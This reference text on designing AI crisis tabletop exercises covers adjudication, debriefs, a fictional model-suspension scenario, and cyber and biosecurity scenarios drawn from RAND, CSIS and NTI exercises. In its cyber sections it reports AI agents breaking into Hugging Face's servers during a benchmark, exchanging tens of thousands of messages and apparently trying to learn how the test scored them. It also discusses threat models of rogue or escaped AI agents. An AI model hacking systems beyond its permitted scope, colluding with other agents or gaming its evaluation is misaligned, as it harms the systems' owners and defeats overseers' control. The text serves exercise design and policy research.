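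RAND writes the second turn of a Day After exercise in advance, so every group faces the same crisis whatever it advised in the first turn. This makes runs easier to compare, but good advice has no visible effect, and participants may leave believing that nothing they did mattered.

Consequences can instead follow from participants' choices, but then someone has to rule on what each choice achieves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, takes three methods for this from a US Naval War College handbook. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules decide the result. In free adjudication, an umpire decides it using professional judgment. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts with the result the rules give and may change it.

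Epstein tested how much the adjudication method matters on 378 scripted player actions from nine games. The games were about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI umpire set the minimum roll of a 20-sided die that each action needed to succeed. Epstein then kept the die rolls fixed and had the same umpire judge the actions again. Between 3 and 6 per cent of outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication, and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication.

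Totals can hide such changes: a panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings. Human umpires may be more or less consistent than these, and Epstein did not measure which rulings were right. Readers should still ask who decided that a containment plan failed, and how they decided it, when an after-action report reaches that conclusion.

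For a short tabletop, a compromise is to write two or three openings for the second turn and use the one that fits the group's decision. Each opening adds preparation, but the facilitator doesn't have to invent consequences on the spot, and organisers can still compare groups that had the same opening.

### The debrief and the measures of success

HSEEP planners start working out how to evaluate an exercise once they have objectives and before the scenario is complete. This makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

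An exploratory exercise has no plan to judge against, so it needs measures that don't assume a correct answer. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes some for exercises on AI-driven influence campaigns. At each stage, participants would list alternative explanations, state their confidence and say what evidence would change their assessment. An evaluator could score these responses without knowing which policy was best. The paper doesn't report results from a trial of this method.

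In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what participants were not told and asks what they would have done differently. Batalis and colleagues held a short debrief after every session and used it partly to find faults in the scenario. The facilitator can also ask directly which parts people did not believe, since the answers show what to change in the next draft.

### When a scenario goes out of date

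AI scenarios become outdated quickly. RAND began running Robot Insurgency in spring 2025 and set its first turn in late 2025 or early 2026, at most about a year ahead, and that date has now passed. After the Hugging Face break-in, officials may also be quicker to suspect AI agents of a cyberattack, and a first turn that relies on their not doing so would then play differently. New defences could also make a once-challenging scenario easy.

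*Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* recommends treating scenarios as assets that gain value over time, because writing one from scratch is slow. In an AI scenario, the decision and the roles may stay usable for years, but assumptions about what AI can do, who has it and what defences exist need checking before every run. The labels on each AI capability show the designer what to check.

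Revising a scenario between runs makes the runs harder to compare, because the new wording may be the reason groups decide differently. Smith and colleagues revised Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is reasonable in exploratory work. Designers should number each version and record what changed. If a change could affect the decision, it is safer to treat the revised version as a new scenario.

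### A worked example: suspending a model

The following scenario was written for this reference. Nobody has run it, and the country, law and figures are fictional. A failure of public services has killed people, and a cabinet must decide whether to order a developer to suspend a widely used AI model before anyone knows the cause of the failure.

It is Tuesday 18 January 2028. An AI model reads transcripts of emergency calls and recommends where to send ambulances, and most hospitals also use it to allocate beds and check prescriptions. The scenario makes one large assumption, that so many services depend on the same model, and requires no dramatic advance in AI. The law allows the government to suspend a model for 72 hours if there is a serious risk to life. Everything else is as it is today.

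| Role | Power over the decision | Pressure on the role |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister (the facilitator) | Chairs the meeting and calls for a decision | Must address the public tonight |
| Health minister | Can move hospitals to paper procedures | Answers for patients whom a shutdown harms |
| Interior minister | Runs the ambulance dispatch centres | Answers for the deaths so far |
| Technology minister | Signs any suspension order | Championed the model |
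| Attorney general | Advises whether the evidence meets the legal test | Expects the developer to sue |
| Head of the cyber agency | Investigates, but cannot compel the developer to share records | Has suspicions and no proof |
| Developer's chief executive | Can suspend the model voluntarily, fully or in part | Fears admitting fault |

Turn 1 begins at 19:00. Since early afternoon, three of the country's 12 dispatch centres have been sending ambulances to the wrong addresses, and 23 people have died waiting. Those three centres have gone back to telephones and paper maps, but the other nine and the hospitals still use the model. The model may be faulty, someone may have attacked it, or something else in the dispatch system may have broken. The group has 45 minutes to decide whether to suspend the model, and for which services. The facilitator asks the group for options and supplies none.

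**Turn 2, 08:00 the next day.** The opening depends on the first decision.

- If the cabinet suspended the model everywhere, ambulances are slow but reach the right addresses. Four hospital patients have died during the switch to paper.
- If it left everything running, a fourth dispatch centre failed overnight and five people died.
- If it took a narrower step, such as removing the model from dispatch or freezing all software changes there, nobody else has died. The developer wants to know when the restriction will end.

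The group must now decide whether to keep, widen, narrow or lift any restriction, and what to tell the public. The death tolls in the first two openings are deliberately close, so that neither choice looks like the obvious mistake. The third opening favours a narrow response. This reflects the designer's judgment, and an after-action report should state this before presenting narrow measures as a finding.

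**Injects**

1. *Turn 1, 19:15, from the cyber agency to everyone.* Investigators have found signs of an intruder in one dispatch centre's network. The signs are weeks old, and nothing connects them to today's failure. Expected response: participants ask whether the other two centres show the same signs.
2. *Turn 1, 19:30, from the hospitals' association to the health minister.* Hospitals need six hours to switch to paper safely, and an immediate shutdown could cost lives. Expected response: participants consider a partial or gradual suspension.
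3. *Turn 2, 08:15, from the developer to everyone.* The company's records show that the model gave correct answers for the addresses it received. The company will not release the full records without a court order. Expected response: participants seek an independent check and ask who supplied the addresses.

**Withheld fact.** The model worked as intended. On Tuesday morning, a contractor updated the software that connects dispatch centres to it, and the update scrambled the address records at the three centres that installed it. A fourth centre is due to install it overnight. If anyone asks what the three centres have in common, the briefer mentions the update. Otherwise participants learn of it in the debrief.

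**Measures of success**

1. By the end of turn 1, the group has stated a decision that officials could carry out, including who is responsible, under what legal power, which services it covers and when the cabinet will review it. A decision not to suspend the model counts if it meets the same standard.
2. Before deciding, the group has named at least three possible causes and said, for each, what evidence would change its decision.

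A group can meet both measures whether or not it suspends the model. Participants should not see the measures beforehand, or they may recite three causes without taking them seriously. At the end of each turn, each participant could privately write down how likely each cause seems, which would help show whether they had really considered the alternatives.

In the debrief, the facilitator reveals the contractor's update and asks which question would have uncovered it sooner. To rerun the scenario with a different cause, organisers can keep the roles, the opening briefing and the first two injects. They would need to rewrite the withheld fact, the briefer's answer about the three centres and the third inject, and check that the overnight events still make sense.

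## What does a cyber scenario need?

The ambulance example would have been a cyber scenario if an intruder, rather than a contractor's faulty update, had scrambled the addresses. The roles and the first decision could have stayed much the same, but ministers would also have wanted to know who the intruder was, whether another attack was coming, and whether the companies that owned the damaged systems would let investigators in. The designer has to decide the answers before play begins.

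### Culprits

The attacker in a cyber scenario can be a state, criminals, or an AI system that no human is directing. Recent events and research make each of these more plausible than when RAND wrote its first AI scenarios.

If the attacker is a state, the obvious precedent is a campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. According to ThreatBeat's *When AI runs the operations*, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding software against roughly 30 targets around the world and had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A state has trade, territory and armed forces to lose, so participants can threaten it or bargain with it.

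Criminals usually want money, and police can arrest them if the country they live in cooperates. The evidence that AI helps them has changed quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI tools mostly struggled and almost never succeeded at the harder challenges, and the uplift was not statistically significant. A scenario in which amateurs use AI to attack a bank still goes somewhat beyond the evidence, but much less than it would have in 2025. Wider access to skills doesn't show that a novice could cause a citywide blackout.

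The third culprit, an AI system acting on its own, used to be the least believable, but the Hugging Face break-in has made it more plausible. *Red Kraken* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, calls that incident a harbinger of a new age of cyber strategy. Nobody can deter or arrest such a system, but its developer may be able to switch it off.

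### A target whose failure hurts people

A cyber scenario for senior decision-makers needs a target that people depend on from hour to hour, such as electricity, water, hospitals, payments or transport. Data theft can do serious damage, but it seldom gives a cabinet reason to meet the same evening.

Few cyberattacks have succeeded on a large scale. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of what strategists expected. He attributes this to three characteristics that have confined most cyber activity to tactical uses, and he expects AI to change all three, though not equally. A designer whose scenario includes dozens of deaths from a cyberattack should label this as an assumption, because it has little precedent.

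A cyber scenario can use a smaller disruption if it comes at a bad moment. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 with members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. It opened in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan. Cyberattacks then disrupted ports on the American west coast for three to five days, while railways and airports kept working. The disruption mattered because the United States was trying to move troops and supplies through those ports; in an ordinary week it would have been an expensive nuisance. The war with Iran in the 1995 exercise by Molander and colleagues likewise gave the attacker a motive and the defender a deadline.

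### Hours and days

Cyber exercises usually cover hours or days, and some attacks move too fast for any committee to respond. Breaking Defense reported on a US Army exercise, set in 2027, in which an adversary used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences. The attacks were arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the Army Secretary, asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation, since commanders might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

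Whether defensive software may disconnect a network has to be decided before an attack. A designer can write an exercise about such permissions, with a first turn set in peacetime and a second that shows what they led to. An exercise for a cabinet works better if it opens after the first damage, when ministers can still affect the next day or two by deciding what to shut down, whom to warn and whether to blame anyone in public.

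### Private owners

Companies own many of the systems that a cyberattack would damage, as well as the AI models that might be involved. Ministers may therefore be unable to see the evidence or carry out their decisions without those companies' help.

In the second move of the CSIS exercise, the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. The attacker targeted the software and IT firms that connect shippers, carriers and terminals with their government customers. The military depended on those firms, but a plan that covered only ports and railways left them unprotected. According to a House committee release on EIN Presswire, participants also had to decide how closely to coordinate with the private operators of critical infrastructure.

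The Army took a more direct approach and invited executives from 14 technology companies. CISA also involved technology companies in its 2024 exercise, but that exercise is now mainly of historical interest. It predates AI agents that can run most of an attack, and CISA has kept the details of the incident secret, so outsiders cannot reuse the scenario or check it against later events.

Inviting a company may not be enough, because an executive who attends as a guest has every reason to be agreeable. The designer should give whoever plays the owner facts the government lacks, some power to act without permission, and a reason to hesitate, such as a likely lawsuit.

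### Robot Insurgency

The best-documented AI exercise of this kind is RAND's Robot Insurgency, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months and reported on in October 2025. In turn 1, participants hear of the 26 deaths in Los Angeles, disruption across the United States and similar attacks in other countries. By turn 2, when they learn that AI agents were responsible, the agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

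The four groups were quite different from one another.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only seven of the 17 participants with government experience had served at the level the exercise simulated. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs an issue came up in, but not which runs. When they write that two groups worried about public panic, for example, a reader can't tell whether those groups included experienced officials.

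Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to respond assertively, partly to prevent a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so blaming the wrong culprit in the first turn could have undermined the response needed in the second.

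Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, but that slightly overstates the case, because disconnecting a data centre also cuts off whoever relies on it. Participants also said they didn't know the wider social and economic effects of the emergency measures they favoured.

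The groups also asked for capabilities that they thought the government lacked:

- a way to shut down particular machines and infrastructure, together with the companies that make and run them (all four runs)
- rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, including who owns an AI agent and whether an attack was an accident
- ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis
- a means of attacking the rogue agent, with suggestions ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons (all four runs)
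- communications that would still work if the agent had compromised ordinary networks (one run)
- backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care (all four runs)
- a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI agent (all four runs)

Participants wanted playbooks for public messaging, international cooperation, targeted shutdowns, rules of engagement, and continuing to develop defensive AI during an attack. Some thought the public should help, even by destroying dangerous machines, but others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. In two runs, participants raised security and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches into so many products.

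The scenario partly prompted the request for targeted shutdowns. Its opening already had the government considering a shutdown of digital systems, and participants refined that idea. They also had reasonable doubts about it, because many of the machines might be imported and a compromised machine might ignore the order. The exercise shows that people in this position want a more precise tool than turning everything off, but it provides no evidence that anyone could build one.

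Outside the exercise, the request for rapid analysis has some support from *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), which recommends giving the government more AI expertise, making critical infrastructure more resilient and using AI responsibly in cyber defence. But Hodgson, Horton and Malone also work at RAND, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

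### How much to reveal about the attacker

Attribution is a setting that the designer controls, and the unknown attacker of Robot Insurgency's first turn is only one position.

Doubt about who is behind an attack can make participants cautious. In a series of cyber games described in a report republished by the Republic of Agora (2025), participants responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was responsible. The doubt was greatest in a game about Russia. One participant described the dilemma by saying, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

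RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, by contrast, begins without an attack. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter post about RAND's results, describes six sessions in 2025 in which RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials again played the president's top advisers. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO that can analyse, write and repair software by itself. China begins fixing the weaknesses in its own networks at unprecedented speed, and the United States starts to lose the access to them that it has long relied on.

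Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a major typhoon, which threatens its communications and semiconductor production. The evidence points towards Beijing but is inconclusive. China might have ordered the attacks, its AI might have escaped its operators' control, or someone else might be exploiting the confusion. The possibility of an escaped AI is presumably why Smith and colleagues include Cyber Surprise in their synthesis on loss of control.

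The participants were very willing to escalate. Many argued for sabotaging LING MAO or for using the remaining access to Chinese networks while it lasted, and others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several thought in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. Yet they also complained that they lacked reliable intelligence about what the Chinese system could do, or even about how advanced comparable American models were.

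Two features of the scenario probably help explain this. Participants didn't know who had launched the attacks, but they knew who owned LING MAO, so they had a target whatever the investigators found. They also had a deadline, because the access they might use was disappearing. Waiting brought better information in the games that The Republic of Agora describes, but in Cyber Surprise it also weakened the participants' position. This comparison is only suggestive, since the games differed in many other ways, including their players. A designer could easily test the deadline's effect with a version of Cyber Surprise in which American access is stable for another six months.

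Fear of another attack also puts participants under time pressure. In Robot Insurgency, participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. So doubt about the culprit and doubt about what comes next may have opposite effects. An organiser who wants to understand the result should change them one at a time, because a briefing that leaves everything unclear mixes the two.

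In the CSIS exercise, the attacker's identity was fairly clear, but its intention was not. The House committee release says American officials in the scenario couldn't tell whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. Lawmakers had to judge whether moving forces would deter China or make matters worse. Uncertainty about intention probably suits experienced players better than a mystery about identity, because a good forensic report can't settle what the attacker intends.

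The exercise is less convincing on how China would behave. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. CSIS concludes that the agent mimicked Beijing effectively and recommends that Congress test draft laws against such agents. But CSIS does not report comparing the agent's choices with those of people who know Chinese planning well, and the documented operations include only those that someone detected.

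The rules also favoured the attacker. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over 10 possible targets, five traditional and five involving AI, and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans set their defences first. Suppose both sides had 20 tokens. If the defenders put two on each target, an attacker who sees this can put five on each of four targets and win them all. Concentrating the defence would have left other targets empty. Real attackers do look for gaps, but this rule guaranteed that the defenders would lose something. The order of play largely explains the finding that the agent moved towards whatever they had left exposed.

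Someone should be able to make progress on the mystery, whichever setting the designer chooses. The cyber agency could hold one piece of evidence, an ally another and the AI developer a third, so that participants learn more by talking to the right people. They may still run out of time. In RAND's Societal Warfare games, Smith and colleagues found that players struggled to attribute the campaign soon enough for the answer to be useful.

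### When do many attacks become a crisis?

Criminals launch cyberattacks on hospitals, councils and companies all the time, and governments leave most of these to the police and IT staff. If AI made them ten times as frequent, the prime minister would have to take charge at some point, but there is no natural threshold for when. A designer who opens the scenario with 26 deaths and an emergency meeting has already decided that the country has passed that point, and participants will probably not question this.

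RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, tried a more ambiguous opening. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior government officials acted as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 2, a competitor appeared with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. Its weights were open, so ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer was no longer much use.

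Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated the discussions, but they list seven:

- when the pace and scale of the attacks amount to a national crisis rather than a routine problem
- how to act against a national champion, when doing so means admitting a failure of government and paying a political and economic price
- how to manage the risk when nobody can evaluate the model reliably and the government has to rely on its developer's account
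- how to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, which is harder to monitor and safeguard
- how to protect critical infrastructure, with proposals that ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems
- how to use the attention and money that a crisis brings to make lasting improvements
- whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries

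The national champion and the open-weight rival were bound to come up because the designers had built the two turns around them. The first issue is more informative. Participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and afterwards wanted escalation thresholds that everyone had agreed in advance. The capabilities and playbooks from Robot Insurgency include no such request, most likely because a mass killing in Los Angeles left participants with nothing to debate. American and European participants may also have had different concerns.

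The scenario cleverly gives FlowGPT state support, which made ministers reluctant to act but also gave them something to bargain with. A scenario about a foreign company would have lost both effects. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. Participants also wanted an assessment, made before any crisis, of how exposed the country's systems were, and independent experts who could evaluate a model. They preferred giving the public specific, practical advice for those most at risk to issuing a general warning or staying silent.

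An exercise can also measure how serious an attack must be before participants would call a cabinet meeting. Suppose criminals disable the computers of four hospitals on Monday. The attack spreads to 15 hospitals by Tuesday, and to 40 hospitals and a company that processes card payments by Wednesday. After each briefing, participants privately write down whether they would call the meeting and which fact decided it. If the health minister would call one on Monday and the finance minister not until Wednesday, the group has found a disagreement that it should settle before a real attack. The organisers could then alter one detail, such as adding a death on Monday, and see whether the answers change.

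A second threshold separates hostile acts from war. In the games described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora, the question "Are we at war?" was at the core of every debate. An attacker may try to keep the answer unclear. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes another exercise, whose organisers want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without setting off open conflict. Scenarios of this kind should not include an event so violent that the players have no doubt they are at war.

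### A check against the Hugging Face break-in

Robot Insurgency had to rely on a guess about what an attack by uncontrolled AI agents would look like, which can now be compared with the break-in at Hugging Face a year later.

The one week that RAND allowed between turns in Robot Insurgency holds up well. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, seven to nine days after the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. A fuller explanation took until late August, however. Participants in Robot Insurgency receive firm confirmation in a single briefing, but a real cabinet might have to act for weeks on a finding that is only probable.

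The idea of many agents working together without human direction also looks more credible now. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the incident and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

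Other parts of the scenario match the incident less closely. The agents in Robot Insurgency are silent and their motives unknown, so participants asked for a psychological analysis of them. The real agents left investigators a large written record, from which METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to understand how the test scored them, a much narrower aim than taking over factories. OpenAI could also act against the agents once it had identified them, whereas RAND's agents had spread too far for anyone to contain. The real victim was a technology company, not a water system or a power grid. The incident makes an attack without a human culprit easier to believe, but it does little to support the scale of the disaster in RAND's version.

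It also suggests that Robot Insurgency left out an important role, the AI developer. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, just as Anthropic had identified the Chinese campaign of 2025. In both cases, the company whose AI carried out the attack was well placed to find out who was responsible. Robot Insurgency's players were members of a cabinet-level committee and could only wish for a partnership with such companies. A revised version could include the developer, let participants ask for its records, and have its executives decide how much to admit.

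An open-weight model would remove that source of evidence, because anyone can run one without the developer keeping any record. Designers could therefore use the second turn of the FlowGPT exercise to study attribution as well as control. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. The two cases that companies traced don't refute him, since undetected attacks never become cases. A designer could reasonably write one version in which the developer's records identify the attacker within a week, and another in which no such records exist.

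## What does a biosecurity scenario need?

After an outbreak, nobody may know for weeks whether there has been an attack, whereas Hugging Face could report within days that its servers had been attacked. A new virus might have come from an animal or escaped from a laboratory, or someone might have released it on purpose, and the first patients could look the same in each case. They would also keep infecting others while investigators looked for the source.

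### Natural, accidental or deliberate

The outbreak's cause affects who can help. If the virus is natural, health authorities lead and foreign governments are mostly partners. If it escaped from a laboratory, investigators may depend on frightened staff for information. If someone released it deliberately, another release may follow, and the police will want evidence from the same patients doctors are trying to treat.

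Two of the best-documented exercises leave players little doubt about whether the outbreak is natural. Dark Winter, which Johns Hopkins University and three partner organisations ran in June 2001, concerned smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. In the script (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, *Dark Winter*, 2001), the president tells the first meeting that someone has presumably introduced the disease deliberately. China later raises the possibility of an American laboratory accident, but nobody has to consider a natural outbreak.

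In February 2025, the Munich Security Conference hosted the second exercise, which it ran with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first briefing already included simultaneous cases in several cities and signs of genetic engineering.

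In a more ambiguous opening, people could fall ill in two neighbouring countries, some near a livestock market and others near a research laboratory, and genetic analysis would take ten days. The health minister wants to send samples abroad immediately. The interior minister wants to seal the laboratory, but the foreign minister fears that sealing it will look like an admission of responsibility.

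AI might shorten the wait. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says AI could help the United States tell natural, accidental and intentional events apart. If participants have such a tool, the designer should decide how long it takes and how often it is wrong, because a quick and certain answer would remove the first turn's main difficulty.

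### The delay before anyone notices

An infection spreads before anyone notices it. In Dark Winter, the attack happens around 1 December and the cabinet first meets on 9 December, by which time laboratories have confirmed 20 cases. Briefers tell the players that symptoms take 9 to 17 days to appear. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), if the people first exposed travelled a lot, a delay like this could let smallpox spread widely before anyone identified it. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, focuses on the first round of transmission for a similar reason.

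The designer needs a hidden timeline that gives the dates of the release, a doctor's first suspicion of something unusual, and a laboratory's identification of the cause. It should also give the number of people who are already infected but still feel well when the first meeting begins, most of whom the participants can no longer help.

The same delay limits how soon a decision can have a visible effect. By Dark Winter's second meeting, on 15 December, there are 2,000 cases, all apparently from the original attack. Even perfect decisions at the first meeting, on 9 December, would have left that figure much the same. By the third meeting, on 22 December, there are 16,000 cases, and many of those patients had probably caught the disease by the first meeting. Players who saw the count rise could easily have concluded that their policies were failing, when the policies had not had time to work.

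Turns two or three weeks apart would be fairer for a disease like smallpox, and a scenario about vaccines or economic damage needs months. But long gaps can skip important decisions. NTI's exercise jumps a year between its second and third moves, and more than 99.9 per cent of its cases occur in that gap, so participants learn of the catastrophe without having made any of the decisions that might have limited it.

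### Health, security and other countries

A biosecurity scenario needs players from health and security who have reasons to disagree. Dark Winter includes several such disagreements. The military wants 2.5 million of the country's 12 million vaccine doses for its own forces because Iraq is threatening Kuwait. By the second meeting, the emergency agencies' efforts to contain the disease are hindering the FBI's search for the culprits, and relations between the agencies and the FBI have deteriorated in several areas.

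Power is also divided within the country. The governor of Texas closes his state's border with Oklahoma, where the outbreak is worst, because he thinks the federal government has failed. A designer working on another country would need to know who can close a school, order a quarantine or stop a train there, and give those powers to different players.

The scenario also needs roles for foreign governments. In Dark Winter, Canada and Mexico ask for vaccine and later close their borders to the United States. In NTI's scenario, 13 countries have cases by the first move. A player in the role of another country's health minister can ask for samples, refuse to share a vaccine, or dispute the official account of where the disease began.

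### The NTI and Munich exercise

NTI's exercise had 14 participants and two co-chairs. They came from universities, policy institutes, companies and public bodies, and included two experts from Chinese organisations and the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute. Two worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. In the scenario, a new enterovirus begins to cause paralysis and respiratory failure in the fictional country of Ankovia. It is related to an enterovirus that usually causes mild illness in children.

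| Move | Cases | Deaths | What participants learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | Thirteen countries have cases, and investigators suspect a deliberate release |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | An extremist group made the virus with the help of AI |
| 14 August 2027 | 856,763,136 | 60,206,021 | Distribution of a vaccine begins, and an international commission starts to investigate |

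The group, called KILL-9, is well funded and has trained microbiologists and virologists among its members. It had posed as a biotechnology company and used biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to predict or design parts of living things. Discussion in the first two moves centred on these tools. In the third, participants acted as members of the commission and recommended ways to prevent the tools' misuse. The organisers gave them six kinds of measure to assess:

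- *Managed access*, in which users must show that they are legitimate before they can use the most powerful tools, did best. Participants thought it moderately to highly effective and feasible.
- *Incentives* also won support, for example making research grants conditional on good biosecurity.
- *Built-in screening of a tool's outputs* seemed valuable but immature. One participant said that current versions "aren't very good".
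- *Codes of conduct* would be easy to introduce, but several participants doubted that they would stop a determined attacker.
- *Punishment* divided the group, partly over whether countries could agree to enforce it.
- *Controls on the data used to train the tools* did worst, because so much of that data is already public.

Severance and colleagues draw six findings from the discussion. They conclude that the scenario is plausible, that AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons while raising the harm they could do, and that existing security arrangements are not ready. They also want developers to lead on safeguards, governments to have an international forum for these risks, and any controls to leave room for beneficial research.

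The organisers' four recommendations, which the participants did not necessarily endorse, are to fund research on safeguards, establish national AI safety institutes that cover biology, share good practice through a global platform, and use AI for disease surveillance, vaccines and detecting weapons programmes. The third includes building support for a forum that NTI itself established.

The first finding is weaker than it sounds because NTI's participants judged the plot plausible after watching it succeed, without having to carry out any of it. Participants in Batalis and colleagues' workshop did have to plan an attack, and they found AI more of a hindrance. NTI's participants disagreed about what AI changes. Some pointed out that an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill, and one argued that governments seldom lack the expertise to make such weapons.

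The exercise also did not test whether the favourite measure, managed access, would have worked. Managed access depends on telling legitimate users from impostors, and KILL-9 had already passed itself off as a legitimate company. In a further turn, participants could have decided whether to approve KILL-9's application to use a design tool, along with a dozen honest applications.

### Credible biology without a recipe

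NTI's report also shows how to make an outbreak believable without explaining how to cause one. In an appendix on how the disease spreads, Severance and colleagues give it a four-day incubation period, a ten-day contagious period and an average of 2.4 infections per case at the start. They took these figures from outbreaks of the natural virus and from clinical guidance. Readers can check them, and none would help anyone make the virus.

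Other documents can follow the same rule. For example, an intelligence briefing can state that investigators found signs of engineering without listing the changes. An invented disease also avoids drawing attention to a real one, but participants then have no history to check the designer's claims against. Borrowing the numbers from a related natural disease, as NTI did, is a sensible compromise.

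An epidemiologist should check the numbers. A biosecurity specialist should read the scenario before anyone else receives it and check the notes after the exercise.

Publishing the model also lets readers find assumptions that matter more than the virus does. Severance and colleagues assume that masks, distancing and similar measures reduce transmission by 40 per cent from day 30, from 2.4 infections per case to 1.44, so the epidemic keeps growing. A two-thirds reduction would have lowered the figure to 0.8, and the outbreak would have shrunk.

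The number of ventilators matters nearly as much. In the model, a tenth of infected people need one, and those who don't get one die. The world has about 658,000, and each patient uses one for 28 days. The model's survival rates imply that if every patient who sought treatment had received a ventilator, there would have been at most about 12 million deaths among the 857 million cases, instead of 60 million. Yet none of the four recommendations mentions ventilators or hospital capacity. Participants had spent the exercise discussing AI tools, so they were unlikely to draw lessons about the ventilator shortage, the main cause of death in the scenario.

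The vaccine timeline is another odd assumption. NTI's report suggests that AI could cut the time needed to develop treatments and vaccines from months to days or weeks. In the scenario, AI speeds up this work, but vaccination doesn't start until day 400, as the story ends.

### Viral Uplift

RAND's Viral Uplift starts when an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues ran ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. As in RAND's other Day After exercises, participants advised the American president.

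Their assessments and advice depended on four judgments, on which they differed:

- *Is AI a force multiplier or a game changer for biological threats?* If it only makes existing dangers somewhat worse, more of the existing defences may be enough.
- *Should governments restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them?* Restrictions affect every user, whereas intelligence work has to find the dangerous few.
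- *At what point should the United States escalate, and what can it deter?* A government can threaten a state that is building a weapon, but threats are less use against a group that expects to die.
- *How much scientific and commercial progress is it worth giving up for security?* The same tools may help to develop the vaccine.

Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted ways to monitor the spread of these weapons and more intelligence and counterintelligence.

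| | NTI and Munich | Viral Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions and participants | One session, 14 participants | Ten sessions, 119 participants |
| How the outbreak starts | An extremist group releases a virus | A virus escapes by accident |
| Participants' task | Recommend how to prevent misuse of AI tools | Advise the president during the crisis |
| Main requests | Managed access, incentives, an international forum | Surveillance and early warning, monitoring of weapons, intelligence |

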